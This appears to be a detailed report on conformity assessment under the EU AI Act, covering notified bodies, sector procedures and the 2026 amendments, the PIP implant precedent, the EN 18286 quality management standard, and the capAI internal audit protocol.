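The company applies separately for assessment of the camera system's technical documentation. The notified body examines the file and, as far as its task requires, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. Suppose 40,000 people come to a match, ten of them banned. The system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other visitors. Stewards then stop 49 people, of whom 40 have done nothing wrong. The company may well describe this in its file as 99.9% accuracy. The notified body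 has to decide whether that is good enough, and the Act gives it no numerical threshold, just as it gives Velden none.

If the notified body has doubts about the file, it can require more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's own tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". For example, if the company tested its cameras only on employees in a well-lit office, the notified body could ask for results from the turnstiles on a winter evening, with separate error rates for people with darker and lighter skin.

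Access to the trained model and its parameters is harder to get. The notified body must make a reasoned request, and can do so only after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. This restriction protects trade secrets. It barely hinders testers measuring how often a system makes mistakes, because they can feed in images and count the errors, but it hinders them more when they need to know why the mistakes happen.

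If the system passes, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which identifies the provider and the system and gives the conclusions and any conditions. If it fails, the provider gets detailed reasons. When the training data caused the failure, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts at most four years for a system in Annex III and five years for a system in a product under Annex I, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment. The provider must also report any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body that issued the certificate then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

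After certification, the notified body periodically audits the provider to check that it still applies its quality management system. The provider must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. The notified body may also retest the certified systems during these audits. Internal control involves no such surveillance, which is one reason Jacobs and colleagues consider Annex VII largely suitable for AI. The quality management system includes post-market monitoring, so auditors can see how the provider deals with errors that customers report. But Annex VII does not specify how often audits take place or require any to be unannounced.

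### How a company becomes a notified body

An outside assessor usually starts by seeking accreditation from a national accreditation body, which applies international standards. A notifying authority then decides whether the assessor meets the AI Act's own requirements, designates it, and informs the Commission and the other member states. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that designates assessors of radio equipment, says on its page *Notification* that only designated bodies may carry out outside assessments under the Act. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025.

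Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses and of that provider's competitors. It may not sell consulting services that conflict with its independence, and it needs enough permanent staff who understand AI, data and the Act's requirements. Accreditation is optional, but the Commission and other member states have only two weeks to object to a notification that includes an accreditation certificate, compared with two months if the authority relies on other evidence.

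European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, recommends a preferred standard for each assessment procedure. For Annex VII, it prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. It reasoned that Annex VII involves more than an audit of the quality management system, because examining technical documentation is part of product certification. The alternatives cover only part of the assessment. EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for auditors of management systems, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under it does not show that a body can assess a technical system. EN ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, which lack the competence to assess a management system.

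The recommendation is not binding but seems sensible. It concerns the assessor's organisation and competence and does not determine how to test face recognition. The *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, listed a European framework for AI conformity assessment as still under development in December 2025.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the codes that limit each designation, with separate codes for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Other codes describe the technology, such as systems that process images and video, generative AI, or "emerging" technologies including AI agents. An assessor of the stadium cameras would need the code for remote identification and probably the one for images and video. These limits should stop a body that knows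 only text analysis from certifying face recognition.

DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced on 10 March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first accredited body for biometric AI under the Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), a British certification group, reported that the same council had given it temporary accreditation. Both accreditations cover remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. DEKRA described itself as authorised to conduct conformity assessments, but an accredited company must still be designated before it can issue certificates under Annex VII. Neither announcement mentions designation, and nor does BSI's page advertising the service, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*.

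These announcements show that there were two accredited assessors for biometric systems in 2026, but not how many bodies national authorities had designated by the end of the year, which may have been very few. Article 35 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, with their identification numbers and the activities each may carry out. A provider would be wise to check for its assessor on that list before paying for anything.

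### Products that follow their own sector's procedure

Under Article 43(3), the provider of a high-risk AI system in a medical device, lift or toy follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product, rather than the whole of Annex VII. That assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, so manufacturers avoid a duplicate procedure. This rule applies to the product laws in Section A of Annex I. For the laws in Section B, which cover vehicles, aircraft and other products, legislators or the Commission have to write the AI requirements into the sector's own rules.

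To find out what these procedures examine, Jacobs and colleagues built a table with every procedure from the AI Act and the Section A laws down one side and every product category across the top. In each column they marked the procedures a manufacturer may use, and numbered the marks to show which are alternatives and which belong together. They then looked up the preferred accreditation standard for each procedure. Because the study is based on legal texts, it can establish which procedures manufacturers are allowed to choose, but not which ones they usually choose.

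Most of the laws draw on standard procedures, called modules, that the EU adopted in 2008 and labelled A to H. The table below describes the combinations that matter most here.

| Modules | What the outside body does | Audit of the quality management system |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Examines the design, often with a specimen; the manufacturer alone ensures that later units match it | No |
| B and F | Examines the design, then checks finished products against it | No |
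| G | Examines each individual product | No |
| H | Approves and monitors the quality system, from design to final inspection | Yes, but without a compulsory examination of each design |
| H1 | Does the same as under H and also examines the design | Yes |

Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors module H1. According to the paper, however, H1 is rarely available under the product laws, with only lifts and cableways named as exceptions. Many other manufacturers could choose modules B, C, F or G, none of which requires an audit of the quality management system. The original Article 43(3) added only the parts of Annex VII on examining the documentation, getting access to data and models, running tests, and retraining a system whose training data was inadequate, so it did not make such an audit compulsory.

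A toy might have an AI component that switches off an overheating battery. If the manufacturer used modules B and C, a notified body would examine the design and the AI component's documentation, and might test the component. No outside body would check who handles complaints about it or who decides when an update is safe. Medical devices, which have their own procedures, are less exposed to this problem. The procedure that manufacturers can use for most higher-risk devices combines an audit of the quality management system with an examination of the documentation.

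Jacobs and colleagues consider the missing audit a serious flaw because AI systems can change after the assessment and their behaviour can be hard to predict from a single inspection. A feedback loop like the one Velden guarded against could make a system more biased over time. An assessor therefore needs to know how the organisation notices and corrects such changes, and has to return later to check that it does. This argument is convincing for a system that keeps learning. A fixed model that detects whether a lift door is blocked is easier to test once, although its maker still needs some way to learn about failures.

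They found another gap in how the Act classifies products, and they call for an urgent correction. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation exempts custom-made devices from outside assessment, except for implants in its highest risk class. Because the Act's classification depends on that assessment, an AI safety component in an exempt device is not high-risk, even if a failure could kill the patient. They give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer of an exempt device avoids both the outside assessment and the Act's requirements on risk management, data and human oversight.

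The gap is probably narrower than it sounds. A custom-made device is made for a particular patient on a written prescription, so mass-produced devices do not count. Hospitals buy most diagnostic software as a standard product. However, AI could make personalised devices more common, and the 2026 amendments left the gap open.

### What Article 43(3) requires after the 2026 amendments

The Commission seemed to have recognised that an audit was missing when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Its draft of Article 43(3) required an assessment of the quality management system for all Section A products, but deleted the sentence that applied Annex VII's provisions on documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite flaw, because under module H a notified body could approve the organisation without having to test or inspect the AI system.

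Legislators had already fixed the problem when the article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the Official Journal published the final regulation. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system and also keeps the provisions that had been deleted.

| Version of Article 43(3) | Audit of the quality management system | Annex VII's provisions on documentation and tests |
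|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | Only if the sector's law requires it | Yes |
| Commission's proposal, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Adopted, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The adopted version also applies point 5 of Annex VII, on periodic audits, so surveillance no longer depends on the module. The paper's warning therefore no longer holds for products that remain in Section A. The notified body must examine the documentation and, where appropriate, carry out tests if the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, but it still does not have to test every AI system itself.

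Article 43(3) no longer applies to machinery, because the regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The matching requirements in the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply by 2 August 2028, must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but they do not have to reflect Article 43.

The problems that Jacobs and colleagues described could therefore still arise. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, but it lets the manufacturer choose modules B and C, module G or module H. A manufacturer could choose a procedure that requires no audit of the organisation, or one that requires no test of the AI system. The new requirements may make up for this if the Commission words them so that an assessor must at least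 check that the manufacturer has a quality management system. As things stand, nothing guarantees that an outside body will examine both the organisation and the system, even though robots and industrial machines are among the products where an AI failure could most easily injure someone.

Some manufacturers of Section A products can also use harmonised standards to avoid a notified body. If a product law lets them assess a product themselves when they follow its standards, they may still do so after adding AI, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues noted that, on a literal reading, a product with this option was not high-risk, because its law did not strictly require an outside assessment. They argued against that reading because it would have made the rule about AI standards pointless.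 The European Union has now written that high-risk classification does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, which fits their interpretation. Manufacturers cannot use this option yet because the AI standards are missing.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product laws already provide equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. This could reduce what product assessors have to check. For medical devices, which have long had detailed rules on quality management, it could remove some duplication. The Commission must not lower the overall level of protection, but whether two requirements are equivalent will often be a matter of judgement.

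Getting started is also easier for notified bodies for products, which can use documents from their existing designations and make a single application where the sector's law provides for one. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper by the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had listed timely national laws and available designating authorities among the conditions for smooth assessments.

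Bodies that already work under a product law may assess AI in products covered by that law before they are designated under the Act, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply. The article sets only the application deadline. If the recitals are right, a body whose application is still pending in August 2028 might have to turn manufacturers away.

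### Paid assessors and the PIP breast implants

Several legal scholars also object that notified bodies assess their own customers, so a strict body risks losing business to a lenient one. The best-known failure of an EU notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company whose silicone breast implants went to several hundred thousand women worldwide.

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, in 1997. Under the law at the time, TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's quality system and the design documents for the implants, and then monitored whether PIP kept to its procedures. It made eight announced visits between November 1998 and November 2008 and found no fraud. In March 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel specified in its documents.

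TÜV Rheinland had never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The purchasing records could have shown that PIP was buying far less approved gel than its output required. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before visits, which was easy when they knew the date. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what TÜV Rheinland's duties had been as a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary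 steps to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients. National law determines whether a patient can claim damages from a negligent notified body.

The German Federal Court of Justice still dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Whether a notified body is liable for the same kind of failure can therefore depend on the country, which makes liability a rather unreliable incentive to be thorough.

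The EU tightened the rules before the court ruled. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers at least every three years, and experts from the Commission and other countries began to take part in assessing the notified bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made much of this binding. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year. They must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices during the visit. For devices in the highest risk class, the checks include, where appropriate, whether the quantities of material a company bought match the number of devices it made, a check aimed at PIP's method.

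These stricter rules also protect patients whose medical devices contain AI, because the provider follows the sector's procedure, but they do not apply to the stadium cameras. Annex VII of the AI Act resembles the old medical device law. It requires audits but does not specify how often, does not require unannounced visits, and leaves further tests of certified systems to the notified body. If the Court of Justice interpreted Annex VII as it interpreted the old law, a notified body that saw no warning signs would have to do very little beyond the scheduled audit.

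A dishonest provider of face recognition could submit one version of its software for certification and install another at a customer's stadium, perhaps one that runs on cheaper hardware and makes more mistakes. An auditor could detect this by comparing the installed software with the certified version. But the right of access in Annex VII covers the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, and does not mention the customer's premises. A notified body can ask the provider for any information it needs, although this may be enough only if the provider is honest.

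The PIP case does not prove that payment caused the failure. A publicly paid assessor would also have missed the silicone if it had announced its visits and checked only documents. Payment by the client may help explain why TÜV Rheinland did no more than the law required, since surprise inspections cost money and annoy customers, but ordinary trust in the client could also explain it. An experiment with factories in India directly tested whether it matters who pays the auditor.

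The 2026 amendments weaken the provider's influence over the assessor for one group of systems. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts a notified body to do the work on its behalf. The notified body can lose the job immediately if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it, so the notified body has less reason to fear losing the next contract over a strict decision.

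## EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act

EN 18286 sets out how a provider can build the quality management system that Article 17 requires. It took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to legal effect, and it is the only finished standard in a larger set.

### From the request to the Official Journal

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. The committee missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated its request that June and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed, according to the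 European Parliament's research service.

About a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that they had found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover. The extension to August was never very realistic, because the drafts still had these basic problems two months before the first deadline.

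In mid-October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on a faster procedure, described in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee. A standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then a formal vote. The faster procedure allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry, and allowed small groups to finish the drafting. A month later the committee set strict time limits on dealing with comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). These measures saved time but left less of it for objections, which affects organisations with few staff most.

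The draft of EN 18286 was the first to reach the enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. It apparently still went to a formal vote, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an online shop's page for the standard, lists a vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. On 14 October the Commission published the reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which gave the standard its legal effect.

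### What the standard requires

CEN and CENELEC describe the final version only in outline. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a framework for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, and as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17. The clauses are public only in the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Its full contents list is free, but the free preview ends about a third of the way through the 55 pages. The draft carries a warning that it could change without notice, so clause numbers and wording may differ in the final version.

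Clauses 1 to 3 of the draft contain the scope and definitions. The draft uses "quality" to mean compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, it also includes what customers expect. For example, employers' satisfaction with a hiring program that saves them time would not count towards its quality under the draft.

In clause 4 the detailed requirements begin. The provider must work out which legal requirements apply to its AI systems and keep reviewing them. It must decide which systems the quality management system covers, and write a compliance strategy that deals with the Act's requirements for the product, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. For each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, the provider chooses one or more of four approaches:

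- harmonised standards with a reference in the Official Journal;
- common specifications adopted by the Commission;
- other standards;
- other technical specifications or solutions, including the provider's own.

The draft's example of the last approach is a company that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own technical solution from a detailed risk assessment. Velden could do the same for its hiring program.

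The titles of the later clauses correspond closely to the 13 aspects in Article 17, which the table groups into 12 rows.

| Aspect in Article 17 | Clauses of the October 2025 draft with matching titles |
|---|---|
| Compliance strategy, including changes to the system | 4.2 to 4.4, 9.3 |
| Design, development and quality control | 8.2, 8.3 |
| Testing and validation | 8.4 |
| Standards and other technical specifications | 4.4.3, Annex B |
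| Data management | 8.5 |
| Risk management | 8.1 |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 7.2, 9.2 |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff | 5.1, 5.3 |

Some clauses come from the tradition of management standards rather than from Article 17. Clause 6.1 covers risks to the quality management system itself, such as a company having only one employee who knows how to run its bias tests. Clause 9.6 covers nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement), and clause 10 covers reviewing and improving the whole system. Clause 8.6, on environmental sustainability, has no counterpart among the 13 aspects listed in Article 17.

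Clause 6.2 requires quality objectives, which the draft defines as measurable goals that the provider sets. Velden would therefore need a number for the acceptable gap between women and men, but the definition would let it choose 10 points instead of 5. Under the draft, severity of harm need not be a numerical measure. For harm to fundamental rights, severity includes how many people are affected, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether any of those people are under 18. These factors give Velden a better idea of what to ask, but they don't set a limit.

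The draft also presents consulting the people a system affects as optional. Annex A describes how to consult them about fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements. A note to the definition of verification adds that a provider "can" consult affected groups, test under real conditions or have independent experts review its work. In standards, "can" expresses only a possibility, and a duty would be written with "shall".

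### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies already had, or were considering, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. The European Commission decided that the standard could not serve for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its objective were too different from the Act's.

In ISO management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, normally on the organisation's own objectives. The EN 18286 draft defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which includes interference with people's fundamental rights. If Velden's program wrongly ranks down a good applicant, the employer may never notice and Velden may lose nothing. That might be a small risk to Velden in the ISO sense, but under the draft it is still a risk because the applicant could be harmed. However, ISO/IEC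 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.

ISO/IEC 42001 also differs in letting an organisation select from a list of controls, as long as it justifies what it leaves out. Adam Leon Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not leave the provider such arbitrary choices.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity, however thorough the audit. Annex D of the EN 18286 draft shows which clauses of the two standards correspond, so a certified company can reuse its document control or staff training and add what is missing. The presumption comes from following EN 18286, so a provider does not need to buy a certificate.

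### What the presumption covers

Annex ZA matches the standard's clauses with provisions of the Act, as in other harmonised standards. The presumption of conformity covers only the provisions listed there, within the standard's scope, and lasts only while the standard's reference remains in the Official Journal. A company that follows every clause on data management but ignores the one on incidents cannot claim the presumption for incident reporting.

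Smith, writing about the draft, says EN 18286 is meant to cover Article 17. The standard would help Velden check its quality management system, but not whether the program itself meets Articles 9 to 15.

It is not entirely clear that the Act grants a presumption of conformity for Article 17. In its 2024 wording, Article 40 grants one to high-risk systems for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which are essentially those in Articles 9 to 15, whereas Article 17 is in Section 3. A recital in the European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies also ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. Smith wrote only that the standard "will hopefully confer" it. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can confer the presumption for Article 17, since it tested ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose. A court could disagree on the 2024 wording, though an authority would struggle to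 justify penalising a provider for following a standard that the Commission had endorsed.

The difference between the two sections matters most for biometric systems, because a provider can use internal control under Article 43(1) only if it applies standards or common specifications for Section 2. If EN 18286 covers only Article 17, a face recognition company that fully complies with it still needs a notified body.

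The draft supports the narrower reading, although the title of Annex ZA seems to suggest a broader one. The title refers to the "essential requirements" that the standard aims to cover, and the draft defines the Act's essential requirements as those in Section 2, but harmonised standards routinely use this title. The introduction refers to Annex ZA for the legal requirements that apply to a quality management system. Clause 4.4 treats compliance with Section 2 as a separate task, for which the provider must choose one of the four approaches. The draft also has no normative references, so it does not make any other standard compulsory. A provider can therefore satisfy EN 18286 by planning to meet the accuracy requirement with its own method, which gives it no presumption of conformity with that requirement.

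There would be no harmonised standard for data, human oversight or accuracy even if a court accepted the argument that clause 8.1, on risks, covers part of Article 9. The company with the stadium cameras would still have to use Annex VII, where EN 18286 would help it only when the notified body assessed its quality management system.

### The standards still to come

The European Parliament's research service reported in late October 2026 that all the other standards were still in development. Smith lists their subjects, and the table adds the latest known stage of each.

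| Subject | Article of the Act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | In development; enquiry draft dated July 2026 |
| Data governance | 10 | In development |
| Logging (includes prEN ISO/IEC 24970) | 12 | In development; experts had agreed on a draft by October 2025 |
| Transparency and instructions | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | In development |
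| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

The list has no separate standard for Article 11, which covers technical documentation. This may matter little in practice, because Annex IV already specifies in some detail what the documentation must contain.

The progress of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of whether the other standards will be ready in time. It took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its reference in the Official Journal. At that pace, a standard whose enquiry begins after 18 December 2026 will not be referenced by 2 December 2027, when the rules for hiring software and biometric systems start to apply. The risk management standard looks more likely to meet that date. The Slovenian edition of its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), appeared six months after that of the EN 18286 draft, so the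 same pace would put its reference in mid-April 2027. Skipping the formal vote could speed up the remaining standards, but EN 18286 may have been one of the easier ones, since experts can agree that a company needs a procedure for bias testing without agreeing on how much bias is too much.

Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance could help Velden, but Article 43(1) does not mention it, so following it would not let a biometric provider avoid a notified body.

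### Private bodies and fundamental rights

Critics object to private organisations writing the AI standards because the standards have to deal with discrimination and other fundamental rights. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that large technology companies are pushing for weak standards while independent experts are few and short of money. The group based this on public documents and interviews with more than ten people involved.

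It counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 55% represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). According to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), almost a quarter of these corporate representatives came from US companies. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two counts are hard to reconcile, possibly because a self-employed consultant could count as a consultant in one and as independent in the other. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference because the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission admits that it has no official figures either.

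Membership figures are also a poor guide to influence over EN 18286 in particular. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. The EU helps to fund these organisations, giving ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000. Those sums cover all their work on standards, not just AI, whereas a large technology company can easily afford to send several people to every meeting.

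In its defence, the Commission says that the work needs technical expertise, much of which is in industry, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also reviews each standard before publishing the reference. Reviewers use a checklist to assess whether the standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices, whether its tests are reproducible, and whether its requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet the last criterion literally, since Article 17 itself requires resource management. After publication, Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

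The objection to private rule-making seems weaker for EN 18286 than for the standards on risk and data, because EN 18286 mainly specifies what a company must organise and write down. A standard on bias could set how much worse a hiring program may treat women than men, which is a political choice. But leaving such limits out of the standards would leave that choice to providers, which are also private bodies, rather than to elected politicians. Common specifications would better suit critics who want public authorities to decide, because the Commission would have to adopt them through a formal legal act.

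### The Ombudswoman's request for transparency

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents. It relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them.

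The group also objected to a statement the Commission had made that January in reply to the group's questions. Referring to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission (2025) had written that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked how this statement fitted with the *James Elliott* judgment, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

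The Commission replied that it was responsible for monitoring the process and checking the results, but that the technical content was for the standards bodies to decide. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explained the law but did not draft text. It argued that the right of access begins only when a reference appears in the Official Journal, and that disclosing drafts and minutes before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this view, the public has had a right to read EN 18286 since 14 October 2026 but still has no right to know who argued for which clause. The Commission also refused to copy the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude employees of companies that provide AI systems. That is a fair reason not to ban such employees, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret.

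The Commission attached an answer from CEN and CENELEC, who cited their rule that working documents should stay within the bodies involved. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Anyone could comment during the public enquiry, but an enquiry comes after the experts have agreed on a draft, so commenters see the compromise without knowing which alternatives the experts rejected.

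These answers did not satisfy Anjinho on transparency. In April 2026 she asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The court had not decided whether the public interest in access also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

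The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. These suggestions are not binding. They also came six weeks after EN 18286 took legal effect, so any change will benefit people who want to follow the standards on risk, data and human oversight, which the committee is still writing.

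## capAI, a procedure for internal assessment

The European standard on conformity assessment is still in development, so a company like Velden has little official guidance on how to assess its own hiring program. Annex VI lists three checks but does not specify what to ask the engineers or what evidence to accept. In March 2022, when the Act was only a draft, researchers mostly at the University of Oxford published *capAI*, a procedure to fill this gap (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022). They promise an "independent, comparable, quantifiable, and accountable assessment" that conforms with the proposed law.

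capAI consists of an internal review protocol, which is a confidential checklist of 40 items, and two short documents for outsiders. The summary datasheet contains the information for the EU's public database, and the external scorecard is an optional page for customers. Floridi and colleagues wrote capAI mainly for providers that use internal control, but they also recommend it to companies whose systems need no assessment at all.

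### The reasoning behind capAI

Floridi and colleagues call an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, technically robust and ethically sound, in that order. They take this order from the "sand cone", a model from manufacturing research in which a factory builds each new capability on top of the ones it already has. A provider should first make sure the system is legal, then that it performs as expected in all conceivable situations. The provider can assess how the system handles ethical trade-offs only after completing these two steps. They consider this last step the hardest because it is largely a qualitative judgement.

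The technical, ethical and legal layers are difficult to separate in practice, as capAI acknowledges. The 6-point gap that Velden found between women and men was a technical shortcoming, an ethical problem and possibly unlawful discrimination, so the company could not have finished its legal assessment before starting on the ethical one. capAI uses car insurance as an example of a trade-off. Women are safer drivers, but the law has already settled the ethical question by barring insurers from using gender to set premiums, because this would discriminate against men.

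capAI treats an AI system as a process. Standards for ordinary software divide its life into concept, development, operation and retirement. Floridi and colleagues renamed the concept stage "design" and added an evaluation stage before operation, because a machine-learning model draws statistical inferences and its biases may only show up in thorough testing. They trace failures to companies that skip a critical task or do it incompletely. A checklist works well against skipped tasks but is less useful against incomplete ones, since a busy manager can tick those off too.

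The capAI team collected 106 cases in which an AI system had caused public controversy, to find out what goes wrong most often. Half involved privacy, about 30% involved bias, and 14% involved decisions that nobody could explain. Holweg called this the most comprehensive database of AI failures to date, according to *Academics launch new report to help protect society from unethical AI* (Floridi, Taddeo and Mökander, 2022). But the percentages cover only failures that became public, which may differ a lot from AI failures as a whole. For example, the database would not include a rejected applicant who never learned how a program ranked her.

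The procedure is a form of ethics-based auditing. The auditor turns a principle, which is usually too vague to test, into a testable claim. For Velden, "fairness" could become the claim that the program's miss rates for women and men differ by at most 5 percentage points. The company then has to disclose which data it used, assess the system's effects on people and the environment, decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risks, document its conclusions, and use them to improve the system.

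### The limits of ethics-based auditing

Much of this theory comes from papers that Jakob Mökander, another of capAI's authors, wrote with Floridi and others in 2021. Those papers discuss the limits of audits fairly openly, and capAI describes many of the same ones.

Some of the limits are conceptual. An audit can establish whether a company followed its principles, but not which principle should take priority when two conflict, which Floridi and colleagues regard as a political question. The audit's designers may also build in a partial view of fairness without noticing. Indirect harm is hard to quantify. If hundreds of employers used the same hiring program, it might reject the same people everywhere, and a test on one employer's applications would not reveal this.

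Auditing also has technical limits. Auditors traditionally assume that a test resembles real use closely enough to predict how the system will behave after release. But AI systems often receive unfamiliar data in use, and developers may update them every few weeks, so a test result can go out of date quickly. Floridi and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the system's performance and the company's processes, and to keep doing so after release.

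The organisational limits may be the most serious. A company can withhold information or change how its system behaves while the auditor is watching. Even an honest audit may achieve nothing if the people who could correct a flaw decide not to. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander et al., 2021) also points out that outside auditors have limited access to a company's internal processes. Floridi compares auditing procedures to water pipes, which can improve the flow of water but not its quality. On this view, a company with poor values will get little from a good audit.

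### The 40 items of the internal review protocol

Each item in the protocol is a statement for the company to confirm, with a note of the supporting evidence and who should provide it. The table gives one typical item from each stage.

| Stage | Items | Typical item | Evidence | Respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–9 | The company has defined performance criteria (8) | Requirement specification | Project manager |
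| Development | 10–20 | It has checked that the data are representative, relevant, accurate, traceable and complete (11) | Data impact assessment | Project manager |
| Evaluation | 21–31 | It has tested the model on extreme values and protected attributes (23) | Short description of the performance | Data scientist |
| Operation | 32–38 | It has a strategy for monitoring changes in the data and the model (34) | Outline, for example with critical thresholds | Product owner |
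| Retirement | 39–40 | It has a strategy for the risks of switching the system off (40) | Outline, for example of what will happen to the data | Top manager responsible for AI |

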